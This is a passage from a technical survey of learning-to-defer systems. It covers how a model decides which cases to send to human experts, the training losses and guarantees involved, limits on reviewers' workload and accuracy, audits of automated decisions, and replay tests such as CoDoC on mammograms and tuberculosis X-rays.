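The method uses each training case twice, once labeled "model" and once labeled "expert". A copy gets less weight if the model or expert named in its label did badly on the case. In the simplest version, a right answer has a weight of 1 and a wrong one a weight of about 0.14. A small network then learns to tell the model copies from the expert copies, which amounts to estimating the ratio of the model's weight to the expert's for each kind of case.

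In the example of 1,000 cases, the ratio would be 1.03 for routine cases, 0.98 for blurred ones and 0.86 for those that need context. The system defers the cases with the lowest ratios first, so those that need context go to the human before the blurred ones. A manager can change the escalation rate by moving the cut-off, without retraining anything.

Soen and colleagues tested the new method on photographs and medical images, using larger neural networks in place of human experts. On clean data the methods performed similarly. When some labels were wrong, some classes were rare or the expert was a specialist, the new method usually ranked first or second. Deferring whenever the model's confidence fell below a threshold did very badly on one set of skin images with a specialist expert. A simpler method, which directly predicts whether only the model or only the expert will be right, beat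 the new method in two settings and failed completely in another.

### Finding the best pair is hard

Even with perfect records, the best combination of model and rejector may be impossible to find in a reasonable time. Mozannar and colleagues studied the simplest version of the problem, where there are two possible answers and the model and rejector each divide the cases with a straight boundary. Without deferral, a standard method quickly finds a perfect boundary if there is one.

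They proved that with deferral, no fast algorithm can always find a pair whose error is even slightly below the 50% expected from guessing, including when a perfect pair exists. The proof assumes that NP does not equal RP. If they were equal, a huge family of problems believed to be hard would have fast randomised solutions.

The proof uses a human who says "no" to everything. The rejector sends this human every case on one side of its boundary, so the system outputs "yes" only for cases that the rejector keeps and the model labels "yes". Finding the right model and rejector then means finding two boundaries so that the "yes" cases are exactly those on the correct side of both, which earlier work had shown to be hard. The theorem is about the worst possible data, so it does not rule out good results on ordinary data.

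For datasets of moderate size, Mozannar and colleagues give an exact algorithm. It is a mixed-integer linear program, a type of optimisation problem in which some variables must be 0 or 1. For each training case, let d be 1 if the system defers, t be 1 if the model would be wrong, and h be 1 if the human was wrong. The program looks for the boundaries that minimise the sum, over all cases, of

max(0, t − d) + d × h.

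The first part counts the model's error only on cases the model keeps, and the second counts the human's error only on cases the human receives. A manager can cap the share of deferred cases by adding one more constraint. The method is hard to scale because 1,000 training cases already require 2,000 variables that must be 0 or 1.

On 1,000 simulated cases, where the best possible pair would be wrong on 7.5% of new cases, the exact algorithm was wrong on 11.2% and the best earlier method on 21.4%. (The algorithm is exact only for the cases it trains on.)

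For larger problems they propose another surrogate loss:

L = −2 log(q(correct answer) + r × q(defer)).

When the human was right, this loss is zero if the correct answer and "defer" together take the whole share, however they divide it. Mozannar and Sontag's loss is smallest in such a case when each has exactly half, so it keeps penalising a model for not learning an answer that the human will supply anyway. In the simulation, the new loss reduced the error to 17.8%.

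Because the model is free to ignore some cases, it may do very badly on the ones it has learned to defer. A manager who later cuts the escalation rate could then get poor answers on those cases. Mozannar and colleagues offer an optional loss term that trains the model on every case.

### What consistency guarantees

Much of the theory concerns whether a surrogate loss is consistent, meaning that minimising it also minimises the system's errors. The "defer" class loss and the one-vs-all loss are both Bayes-consistent, the basic version of this property, which assumes that training can choose from every possible function. That guarantee doesn't extend to models limited to straight boundaries. In simulations by Mozannar and colleagues, a perfect pair of straight boundaries existed, but training with either loss failed to find it.

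Realizable consistency addresses that failure by guaranteeing that minimising the loss will find a perfect pair if one exists among the models the developer is considering. A perfect pair rarely exists for real data, so this guarantee is also limited.

Mozannar and colleagues proved that their loss is realizable-consistent but could not determine whether it is Bayes-consistent. In *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), Mao, Mohri and Zhong proved that it is, as long as deferring is penalized only for the human's errors. They also showed that, if the factor of 2 in the loss is left out and every possible function is allowed, the system's error exceeds the best possible error by at most √(2t), where t is how far the loss is above its minimum. To guarantee an error rate within one percentage point of the best, t would have to be 0.00005 or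 less. Developers usually cannot check this, because the minimum is unknown on real data.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) obtained similar guarantees for training a rejector on top of a finished model when the choice is between two candidates, such as the model and one human. The theory therefore no longer gives a clear reason to prefer joint training.

Guarantees of this kind usually hold for one fixed review cost. Soen and colleagues moved the cut-off to get different escalation rates, which their proofs do not cover, but the system still performed well. Montreuil and colleagues object more broadly that consistency describes the end point of successful training, not how training gets there. Their alternative keeps a softmax for the answers and gives each expert a separate yes-or-no output, so that learning about the experts does not interfere with learning about the answers.

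A loss that lacks consistency can go wrong in ways that are easy to miss. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, consider a system that chooses an expert and also decides whether to acquire extra information for that expert. Suppose the first expert has a penalty of 0.10 without the information and 0.90 with it, and the second has a penalty of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without the information. One natural-looking loss multiplies a term for choosing the expert by a term for acquiring the information, and it trains the system to pick the second expert. This happens because the loss counts the 0.90 penalty against the first expert, even though the system would never use that option.

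On real data, the choice among the better losses has made little difference to accuracy. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) compared six on three datasets with human answers:

| Task | System accuracy | Share of cases sent to the human |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech and offensive tweets | 91.6–92.2% | 41.4–55.5% |
| Predicting reoffending | 66.0–66.8% | 30.5–51.7% |
| Small photographs | 96.3–96.8% | 22.6–35.7% |

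The accuracies differ by less than a percentage point, but the share of cases sent to the human differs by 13 to 21 points. These are averages of only three runs, and for some losses the share varied a lot between runs. Even so, two systems with the same data and nearly the same accuracy can have very different escalation rates because of a technical choice in training.

### What the system cannot see

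Every method so far has to estimate the human's accuracy from information the system has about the case. Nalisnick and colleagues examine how good that estimate needs to be.

Suppose a rejector cannot tell the blurred cases in the earlier example from those that need context. The human gets 240 of these 300 cases right, so a calibrated rejector estimates the human's chance of being right at 80% for all of them. The model's confidence is 70% on the blurred cases, so the system defers them and gains four right answers. On the cases that need context, the model's confidence is 80%, the same as the estimate for the human, so deferring seems to gain nothing. The system keeps these cases and misses the 16 right answers that the human would have added.

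Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a calibrated rejector makes the fewest errors if and only if it can separate the cases where the human is better from those where the model is better. In this example, it can do so if it also receives the model's output, because the two kinds of case differ in the model's confidence (70% versus 80%). Madras and colleagues included the model's output for this purpose, but most later systems have left it out.

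The more detailed the human's expertise, the more complex the boundary becomes. Nalisnick and colleagues point out that a rejector might eventually have to learn so much of what the human knows that the human would be unnecessary. That seems unlikely in many settings, because recognising that a case needs a specialist is often much easier than deciding it, as in the example, where the rejector only has to recognise which cases need context.

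Hidden information is a more serious problem. Suppose 100 cases look identical to the system, and the model is right on 80% of them. In 50 of the cases, the human knows something that is not in the file and is always right. In the other 50, the human knows nothing extra and is right 56% of the time. The human's average is 78%, so the rejector does best by keeping all 100 cases and getting 80 right. If it could tell in which 50 cases the human had extra information, it would defer those and get 90 right.

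Training cannot recover those ten answers, because the system has no information to tell the cases apart. Nalisnick and colleagues show that the loss disappears only if the hidden information never changes whether the human's chance of being right is above or below the model's confidence.

Yet hidden information is one of the main reasons to defer. A human can outperform a model that has the same information if the model is too simple or was trained on too little data, but better models and more training data reduce that advantage. They don't help when the model's input lacks a fact that the human has. As models improve, a larger share of the cases still worth deferring should be ones where the human has information the system lacks, and those are the hardest for a rejector to identify.

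Deferral can still work if the system can tell that a fact is missing, even when it doesn't have the fact. A machine can detect that an envelope has no street number, even though it cannot know which yellow house stands across from the gas station. In the example of 1,000 cases, the human is right on 96% of those that need context, so deferring them all works well even though the system never sees the context. The system has trouble choosing which cases to defer when nothing in the file shows whether the human will know more.

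It is still unclear how often that happens in practice. Nalisnick and colleagues' deferral results are proofs that assume both the human and the model are calibrated, and their experiments with real human answers tested ways to combine answers, not ways to choose who decides.

One recommendation is to combine the human's and the system's answers when the human has a lot of information that the system lacks. The combined answer then reflects that information, and nobody has to predict in advance when it will help. But this requires a person to answer every case. A system could combine answers only on the cases it defers, but it would still have to choose those cases without the information only the human has.

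## Limited human time, changing experts and missing feedback

The optimal rule assigns the same fixed penalty to every review. But when reviewers have more cases than they have time for, the main drawback of reviewing one case is that another goes unreviewed.

### The price of a scarce review

Suppose people have time to review B cases. The system makes the fewest errors if it ranks the cases by a − p, the human's expected advantage over the model, and sends people the top B, leaving out any case where the model is more likely to be right. Raising the penalty for deferral, c, until only B cases have an advantage greater than c gives the same result, because both methods select the cases with the largest advantages.

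In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, a review saves an average of $8 on each of the 100 cases that need context and $1 on each of the 200 blurred ones. If people have time for 100 reviews, the system can set the price of a review anywhere between $1 and $8 and send exactly the cases that need context. If staff cuts leave time for only 60, the price rises to $8 and the model keeps 40 of those cases. The escalation rate falls from 10% to 6% and the system gets about six fewer cases right, although the AI has not changed.

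The price also shows the value of adding staff. Each extra review costs $5 and saves $8 up to the hundredth review, but only $1 after that, so it is worth hiring only enough staff for 100 reviews.

Staff capacity is usually set by the day or the shift. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) points out that balancing a workload over a month is not the same as balancing it daily. Suppose 30 cases that need context arrive on Monday and none on Tuesday, and the staff can review 15 a day. With a fixed price of $5, the system would send the staff twice as many cases as they can review on Monday and none on Tuesday.

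### When cases have to wait

Holding half of Monday's cases until Tuesday would solve that problem, but waiting has its own drawback. Saketos and colleagues therefore penalize each deferral for the review plus all the extra waiting that the deferred case causes.

In their main experiments, a wrong answer costs 1, a review costs 0.25, and each query in the queue costs 0.03 per round. One query arrives every round, and the experts, who are always right, have a 35% chance of finishing one. If waiting were free, the system should defer whenever the language model's accuracy is below 75%. But a review takes 1/0.35, or about 2.9, rounds on average, so each query already in line adds about 0.09 to the price of joining it. In the last round, when no later queries can suffer a delay, the formula gives these thresholds:

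| Queries already waiting | Defer if accuracy is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 4 | 35% |
| 6 | 18% |
| 8 (queue full) | Never |

Deferring an early query can add more total delay than deferring a later one, because the queries that arrive after it also have to wait. All the thresholds rise when reviewers work faster, so hiring staff can increase the share of queries deferred and a busy afternoon can reduce it, even if the model stays the same.

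Using these thresholds requires knowing the model's true accuracy at each level of confidence. On medical exam questions, the agreement among a model's 20 answers gave almost no information about accuracy unless all 20 agreed. A version of the system that treated the level of agreement as the model's accuracy had 20 to 65 times the excess cost of the best version that learned from reviews, where excess cost is measured against an ideal policy given the true accuracies. On two sets of maths problems, where agreement was more informative, treating it as accuracy worked about as well as the main learning method.

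On a social platform, a harmful post stays visible until someone removes it, so a delay in review can let it do more harm. The system in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) estimates how much harm a review would prevent over the post's lifetime. It sends the post to human reviewers only if a weighted version of that estimate exceeds the number of similar posts already in the queue.

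In the simulation, one kind of post was usually harmless and the other was almost evenly split between harmful and harmless. Reviewing a post of the second kind prevented about four times as much harm as reviewing one of the first, because the AI's best guess about it was so often wrong. New posts arrived faster than people could review them, and for a fifth of the time the reviewers' capacity fell by more than three-quarters.

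The new method's losses stayed close to the best the limited staff could achieve. Policies that did not take the queue into account did much worse, and their excess losses generally grew in proportion to how long posts stayed up. One of those policies was given the arrival rates and the staffing at every moment and lacked only the current queue length, so a good staffing forecast was not enough to keep losses low.

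### Choosing among several people

With several experts, the system should give each case to the model or person most likely to be right. A reviewer who is best at everything would receive every case unless workloads are limited. Even then, giving each case to the best person still free can waste that person's time.

Suppose two letters arrive, one smudged and one with a foreign address, and two keyers can take one each. The senior keyer reads either kind correctly 95% of the time. The junior keyer reads 90% of smudged letters correctly but only 60% of foreign addresses. If the senior keyer takes the smudged letter because it arrived first, the pair gets an average of 1.55 letters right. Swapping the letters raises the average to 1.85.

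Alves and colleagues solve this problem for a whole batch of cases at once. Their system estimates how likely the model and each person are to be right on every case. A solver then searches for the assignment with the highest expected number of right answers that keeps everyone within their limit. Managers set the limits while the system is running, so they can give someone on leave a limit of zero without retraining anything.

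A single model estimates the accuracy of each reviewer on the team, with the reviewer's identity as one of its inputs. It can learn from ordinary records in which only one person judged each case, and patterns in one reviewer's errors can help it predict the errors of a colleague with a short record. Learning to defer often requires human answers to every training case, which *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) describes as often unfeasible.

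The test used synthetic applications for bank accounts, about 1% of them fraudulent. One model flagged suspicious applications, and these alerts were split among nine simulated analysts and a classifier. In the main setting, rejecting an honest customer cost about 6% as much as accepting a fraudster. Across six combinations of costs and alert rates, the method reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with the alternatives. However, the classifier and each analyst had to take roughly a tenth of the alerts, so the analysts always handled about 90% of them. The result is evidence that the method divides work among analysts better, but it doesn't show whether they could have handled fewer alerts.

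*No Need for "Learning" to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) avoids training a rejector. It uses conformal prediction to produce a set of possible answers for each case, and the system keeps the case if the set contains only one. If the set contains "cat" and "dog", the system looks only at how well each person has told cats from dogs in the past and asks the person who did best. Adding an expert requires only a record of that person's answers.

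The test of the method used real people's answers to 9,000 small photographs. One network alone was right on 92.4% of them, and the most accurate person who had labelled each photograph was right on 98.9%. Combining the network with people raised accuracy to 99.6%, but sent 63% of the photographs to people. The method spread this work among more people, so each person who received any photographs got about 4 on average, compared with 49 when the most accurate person always answered.

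In a second test, people saw distorted photographs while the network received clean ones, so the network outperformed even the best person. Accuracy was highest when the system sent only about 5% of the photographs to people.

These accuracies come from whichever setting did best in the test, so a new system would probably do slightly worse. The method also needs a long record of each person's past answers. With about 150 answers per person, it was no more accurate than the best person, and with fewer it did worse. The system can drop a departing employee at once, but it has little basis for sending cases to a new one, who has no such record.

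### Reviewers who tire

A reviewer's accuracy can also change within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of cancer-free cases they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning.

Mou and colleagues change the optimal rule to use the human's current accuracy rather than their usual accuracy. Their rejector is a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one case to the next. With each new case, it receives a signal of whether the expert's last known answer was right. It can learn the usual pattern of a shift and react to recent mistakes.

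They compared it with an ordinary deferral system on three tasks, all with simulated experts:

| Task | How the expert's accuracy changed | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | Followed the record of one of three real annotators | 0.9 to 3.3 points of accuracy |
| Chest X-rays | Followed a fatigue pattern over a working week | AUROC from 0.79 to 0.84 for one group of radiologists and from 0.77 to 0.81 for another |
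| Hate speech | Followed one of three invented curves | 0.9 to 1.4 points of accuracy |

AUROC is the chance that a system ranks a random X-ray with a finding above a random one without it. For the X-rays, Mou and colleagues exaggerated the drift to make differences between the methods easier to see, so the gain in a real hospital would probably be smaller. They also replayed the three annotators' real answers to the photographs and found gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points. With only 200 answers per annotator, the 0.8-point gain could be due to chance.

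Most of the improvement on the photographs came from accounting for how far the session had progressed. Withholding the expert's recent record lowered performance by at most 0.36 points, and a simpler system with a separate rejector for each time step did about as well as the recurrent one. This is partly because the simulated experts followed the same curve in training and testing. The record mattered more when an expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly, but even then it added at most about 0.6 points.

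As the expert tired, the system kept more cases. The escalation rate can therefore fall because the experts have become less accurate, even if the AI has not changed. If the system stops deferring to a tired expert, it also stops receiving that expert's answers and cannot detect a recovery, for example after lunch. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring anyway to check whether the expert has recovered.

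### Cases unlike the training data

A system estimates its own accuracy and that of the humans from older cases, so its estimates may be wrong when the incoming cases change. Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* that a system should switch between deferral policies when it receives unfamiliar cases.

Pearson (2024), in an earlier thesis of the same title, describes one way to do this. The system checks whether enough training cases lie close to the new one. If so, it compares the model with the people as usual. Otherwise, it ignores its case-by-case estimates and sends the case to the person with the best overall record, as far as workloads allow.

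The thesis tested this on fraud alerts with five simulated analysts, who received 40% of the alerts. Pearson added random noise to a fifth of the alerts. Under heavy noise, weighted errors totaled 4.83 per 100 alerts with switching and 5.89 with standard learning to defer, counting each missed fraud as 1. When the noise affected only the numerical fields, the totals were almost identical, at 5.06 and 5.07.

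Switching helps if people handle unfamiliar cases better than the model does, as the simulated analysts did. The system must also recognise those cases. Heavy random noise makes an application look unlike anything in the training data, but an application that a fraudster has copied from an ordinary one looks familiar, so the system would treat it as usual.

### Errors that nobody sees

All these methods learn from past answers, but a working system often receives the correct answer only for cases that a person reviews, so errors among the automated cases stay hidden. The reviewed cases are a poor guide to those errors because the system selected cases for review that seemed different from the automated ones.

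Missing feedback can also make a mistaken estimate permanent. Suppose a language model is correct 60% of the time at a certain confidence level, and the system should defer whenever accuracy is below 75%. There is a 13% chance that the first four answers people review are all correct. A system that relies only on those four reviews will estimate the accuracy at 100% and stop deferring cases at that confidence level, so it will get no more reviews that could correct the estimate.

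The pessimistic estimates of Saketos and colleagues guard against this. In their experiments with 100,000 queries, four right answers out of four would give an estimated accuracy of only 3%, and the estimate would pass 69% only after 39 right answers in a row. This caution requires extra reviews. The method also assumes that accuracy at each level of confidence never changes, so it could miss a decline after the reviews stop.

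Lykouris and Weng found that a system can neglect a whole category of cases. In one simulation, posts of one kind, half of them harmful, filled the review queue early on. Posts of another kind, 95% of them harmful, began to arrive later. The system always sent reviewers to the longer queue, so they never saw a post of the new kind, and the AI kept misclassifying those posts. Lykouris and Weng propose giving priority in the queue to one post at a time from the kinds that the system has too little data on.

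Lykouris and Weng object to setting aside a fixed part of the staff for labelling, since the number of posts fluctuates and some of that time would go to waste. But targeted labelling focuses on cases where the system is uncertain, so it can miss errors where the system is wrongly confident, such as those on patients with fluid around the lung but no chest tube in the earlier X-ray example. To find those errors, people also need to check a random sample of automated cases.

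People can check some kinds of case more often than others, as long as every case has a known, nonzero chance of being checked. For example, they might randomly check one in 10 letters for which the AI's confidence is 90%, and one in 100 for which it is 99%. Counting each error they find as 10 errors in the first group and 100 in the second gives an unbiased estimate of the total number of errors.

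The number of checks depends mainly on how precise the estimate has to be. If about 3% of automated letters are wrong, a simple random sample of roughly 1,200 will usually measure the error rate to within one percentage point. At $5 a check, that costs about $6,000. A sample of this size is about 0.1% of a million automated letters but more than 10% of 10,000, so audits are a much heavier burden for small systems. An equally precise estimate for each month or customer group needs a separate sample of that size for each one.

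If reviewers have no spare time, each audit also displaces a useful review. In the example of 1,000 cases with time for 100 reviews, using ten of those reviews for audits means ten cases that need context stay with the AI. The expected cost of errors rises by $8 per case, or $80 in total.

Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) randomize the routing itself in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*. Experts can come and go, their accuracy can change, and the system learns only whether the answer it used was right. On some cases it therefore picks at random from all the possible answers and available experts. Under the paper's assumptions, the guaranteed upper limit on the average excess loss falls about tenfold when the number of cases grows a thousandfold.

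A random diagnosis could harm a patient, and the method still needs feedback on whether the model's own answers were right. An audit can provide that feedback without random actions, because the AI's answer can remain in effect while a person checks it.

The person checking the AI's answers can be wrong too. In the example of 1,000 cases, the AI is right on 98% of routine cases and the human on 95%. If each case has two possible answers and the errors are unrelated, the two disagree on 6.8% of routine cases. An auditor who counted every disagreement as an AI error would report more than three times the true rate of 2%. Measuring the true rate requires correct answers that do not depend on the same reviewers, which Leitão and colleagues say organisations often cannot get.

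Having three people check every sampled case would triple the work. Sending reviewers only the cases where the AI and the first checker disagree takes less time, and in this example adds a second look at about 7% of the sample. This misses cases where the AI and the checker make the same mistake. That happens in only 0.1% of routine cases if their errors are unrelated, but it will happen more often if both misread the same smudged letters.

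## Tests on recorded human decisions

The cheapest way to test a deferral system is to replay old cases. A hospital's archive may hold a radiologist's decision on each scan and the patient's eventual diagnosis. Researchers score each stored scan with an AI, then calculate how well a routing rule would have performed, using the AI's answer for cases the rule keeps and the radiologist's recorded decision for cases it defers. A replay puts no patients at risk, and researchers can test hundreds of rules on one archive, as long as they tune each rule on some cases and score it on others.

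### CoDoC

The best-known early example is CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), developed mainly at Google and DeepMind. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, the preprint of a study that *Nature Medicine* published in July 2023. Hospitals usually cannot modify a diagnostic AI they have bought, so CoDoC leaves it unchanged and learns only when to rely on it. CoDoC does not use the medical images. For each past case, it needs only the AI's score between 0 and 1, the clinician's opinion, and the true diagnosis, for example from a biopsy.

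CoDoC looks for the ranges of scores in which clinicians do better than the AI. Two measures matter here: sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, and specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. Suppose the AI flags every mammogram that scores above some cut-off. Deferring one of these helps if the woman is healthy and the clinician would clear her, and does harm if she has cancer and the clinician would miss it. If λ is the weight on sensitivity, the advantage of deferring at a given score above the cut-off is

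(1 − λ) × (share of healthy women who have this score and whom clinicians clear) − λ × (share of women with cancer who have this score and whom clinicians miss).

Below the cut-off, deferring helps when clinicians catch a cancer and does harm when they raise a false alarm.

For example, suppose the scores just above the cut-off cover 5% of healthy women and 2% of women with cancer, and clinicians clear 80% of these healthy women and miss 30% of the cancers. Deferring these cases raises specificity by 4 percentage points and lowers sensitivity by 0.6, which is worthwhile if the two measures are weighted equally. The highest scores might cover 40% of women with cancer and 0.1% of healthy women. Even if clinicians miss only 5% of those cancers, deferring lowers sensitivity by 2 points and raises specificity by at most 0.1. The AI should therefore decide the cases with the highest scores, and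 usually those with the lowest scores too, and defer a range in the middle to clinicians.

When the records contain few cancers, many ranges fit them equally well. CoDoC chooses among these ranges by spreading each past case over neighbouring scores, which smooths the estimates. On large archives, this gave nearly the same results as searching for the best thresholds, but it did better on a US archive with only 26 cancers for tuning.

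The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women in the UK, 414 of whom had a cancer confirmed within 39 months. In the UK, two readers examine each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human reads per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers, with a third if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| CoDoC, deferring to that process | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |
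| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% | 1 |
| CoDoC, deferring to the first reader | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |

In the headline result, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% compared with double reading, at the same rate of missed cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. The specificities in the table imply a somewhat smaller reduction of about a fifth, from 3.9% of healthy women to 3.1%. The workload figure implies that CoDoC deferred roughly a third of the women's cases.

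Dvijotham and colleagues also describe the version that defers to a single reader as more accurate than double reading. It had fewer false positives, but its sensitivity was 3.2 percentage points lower, so it detected about 13 fewer of the 414 cancers. In the study's statistical tests, a drop of up to 5 points counted as no worse, which is a generous margin for cancer screening.

On the small US archive, CoDoC raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9% while matching the radiologists' sensitivity and requiring 53% fewer reads. But that test included only about 30 cancers, so a single missed cancer would change the sensitivity by 3 points.

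The tuberculosis test used chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh. Radiologists and five commercial AI systems had each judged who needed a laboratory test for the disease. For three of the systems, CoDoC sent between a quarter and a third of the X-rays to radiologists, which reduced false positives by 5–15% without a significant loss of sensitivity. Each of these three systems was at least as accurate as the radiologists on its own, so the gain came from a group of X-rays that the radiologists judged better.

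The other two systems were the most accurate, and CoDoC gave no clear gain with either. To look for a better rule, the researchers allowed up to ten separate deferral ranges and tuned them on the test cases themselves, which is normally invalid because it inflates the results. Even then, the results barely improved. This rules out a large gain from any rule that uses only the AI's score. A rule that also used the X-ray might still help.

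CoDoC had not been used on live patients when the study came out. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, call the work "purely theoretical" and say the team was working with outside partners to evaluate it further. The team also released the code.

Later research has extended deferral to parts of an image. The system in *DeferredSeg* (2026) outlines organs and other structures in medical scans and hands over only the regions where its outline is uncertain. The corrections are simulated, using clinicians' old annotations or artificial experts. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers other AI that is used in live screening in Germany.

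### Automating the clear mammograms

In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (2022), Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues tested a simpler rule on past German mammograms. The AI marks exams that score below a lower threshold as normal and those above an upper threshold as suspicious, and a radiologist decides the rest. Vara, the company that developed the AI, funded the study.

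The researchers set the thresholds on exams from six screening sites and applied them unchanged to 82,851 exams from two other sites. They weighted the results to match the real share of cancers in screening.

| Who decides | Normal exams the AI clears | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | None | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 91.3% | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Both, with the most automatic clearing | 73.8% | 86.8% | 95.9% |
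| Both, main setting | 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| Both, with the least automatic clearing and the most warnings | 44.5% | 93.3% | 91.0% |

The AI alone did worse than the average radiologist on both measures, but the main setting did better than either the AI or the radiologist. This result, called complementarity, arises because the AI was more accurate than the radiologists on the exams where it was most confident. The other settings strike different balances between missed cancers and false alarms.

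The archive includes only cancers that screening detected, so the 87.2% sensitivity is the share of those cancers that one radiologist found. Cancers that both readers missed are absent, so the replay results don't reflect whether the AI would have caught or cleared them. The UK archive did include cancers diagnosed later, which helps explain why sensitivity looks so much lower there.

The replay also tests a more automatic system than the one Leibig and colleagues propose for clinics. In their proposal, the radiologist would get a prefilled report for each exam the AI classifies as normal, and a warning after dismissing an exam the AI classifies as suspicious. The radiologist could overrule the AI in both cases. The replay assumes that the radiologist always accepts the AI's answer. In practice, radiologists might correct some of the AI's mistakes and reject some of its correct warnings,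 and checking prefilled reports would take up some of the time saved.

### Tweets and galaxies

Tests outside medicine can also use real human answers. In *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024) tested seven methods on several datasets. One contained about 25,000 tweets, some with hateful or offensive language, and another contained 10,000 photographs of galaxies that people had classified as smooth or not. The table compares a plain confidence threshold with the training loss that Mozannar and colleagues proposed in 2023.

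| Target share sent to the human | Tweets, learned deferral | Tweets, threshold | Galaxies, learned deferral | Galaxies, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90.8% | 90.8% | 74.3% | 74.3% |
| 50% | 92.4% | 92.6% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| 30% | 93.0% | 92.8% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| 20% | 92.3% | 91.9% | 85.3% | 85.4% |
| 10% | 90.8% | 90.4% | 84.9% | 85.0% |
| 0% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 84.1% | 83.9% |

Learned deferral matched the human's accuracy on the tweets while sending the human only a tenth of them. On the galaxies, the AI was much better than the human, so sending half the photographs to the human made the system worse than the AI alone. Learned deferral and the threshold were almost equally accurate on both tasks.

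A replay includes both the human's and the AI's answers to every deferred case, so it can also be used to measure how much the human adds on those cases. With 10% of tweets deferred, the human was 29.5 percentage points more accurate than the AI on those tweets. The whole system gained only 3 points because the answers to the other 90% did not change. For the galaxies, the human's advantage on the last 10% was 8.9 points, but this could not be distinguished from zero after correcting for the many comparisons.

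The same analysis of chest X-rays found a significant benefit from deferral for men but not for women. Palomba and colleagues conclude that deferral helped only the men, but the estimates for women were also positive, and the whole test set had fewer than 900 X-rays, so the women may have benefited too.

A test can overstate the human's accuracy if the human's own answers help determine which answers count as correct. For the galaxies, the correct answer is the majority view of 30 people, and the "human" is one of those 30 chosen at random. One vote in 30 has little effect, but the bias can be large in a smaller group. If three people answered yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, each would agree with the majority 75% of the time. One of the medical datasets in *DeferredSeg* has this problem, because the three clinicians who serve as the experts also provide the consensus used as the correct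 answer. For two others, the researchers did not use the experts' annotations to determine the correct answers.

### Invented experts

Datasets of real human answers are scarce. When they wrote *FiFAR*, Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) knew of only two public datasets suitable for training a system to choose among several real people. One contains 4,374 chest X-rays, and the other contains 1,471 tweets with an average of 87 answers per person. Many researchers therefore take a standard set of labelled images and simulate the human's answers.

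A common way to simulate an expert, used by Mozannar and Sontag, is to make it perfect on some classes of image and have it guess on the rest. Each of the ten experts in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) is always right on certain classes and always wrong on the others. In *When More Experts Hurt* (2026), a "dog expert" is right on 88% of photographs of five breeds and 75% of photographs of other dogs, and guesses on everything else.

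These strengths are easy for a rejector to learn. To find the dog expert's best cases, it only has to recognise certain dogs, which the classifier is already learning to do. A real person's strengths, however, may depend on details that no label records.

The designer of an invented expert also largely determines the escalation rate by choosing how accurate the expert is. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* points out that a system rarely defers to experts who are too weak and hardly needs its classifier if they are nearly perfect.

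Mozannar and colleagues tested their method on both invented and real humans, so their results show how much the choice matters:

| Task | Human answers | Learned deferral | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated data with a perfect solution | Invented | 97.9% | 88.2% |
| Simulated data without one | Invented | 87.9% | 79.7% |
| Small photographs, expert perfect on five of ten classes | Invented | 79.5% | 74.7% |
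| Small photographs | Real | 96.9% | 96.6% |
| Hate speech | Real | 92.4% | 92.6% |
| Predicting reoffending | Real | 67.0% | 67.8% |
| Cloudy areas in chest X-rays | Real | 91.3% | 89.9% |

Learned deferral was 5 to 10 points more accurate than the threshold when the human answers were simulated. On the nine tasks with real human answers, five of which are not shown here, it was more accurate on four, by at most 1.4 points, and less accurate on five.

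One likely reason is that some real people are about equally accurate on every case in the test. The crowdworkers who labelled the small photographs were right about 95% of the time on average, according to Bary and colleagues. If the human's accuracy barely varies, a threshold on the model's confidence is already enough to identify the cases where the human helps most.

Alves and colleagues tried to make simulated experts more realistic by creating 50 fraud analysts whose chance of error typically depends on about twelve details of each bank account application. One method predicted each analyst's errors and used those predictions to assign the applications. The other ranked applications by the fraud model's score and randomly assigned analysts those ranked below the automatic rejections.

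With the full team, the random method had lower error costs than predicting the analysts' errors in every setting the researchers tested. Predicting errors did better when the team consisted only of simpler analysts, such as those who relied on fewer details or mostly followed the model's score. The researchers suggest that the training data contained too few frauds for the method to predict the analysts' errors well. A benchmark with only simple experts would have favoured a method that did worse with more complex ones.

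Tests with artificial experts can reveal faults that also occur with human decisions. Montreuil and colleagues found that problems with some training losses, first seen in such tests, also appeared with the real crowdworkers' answers.

### What replay cannot show

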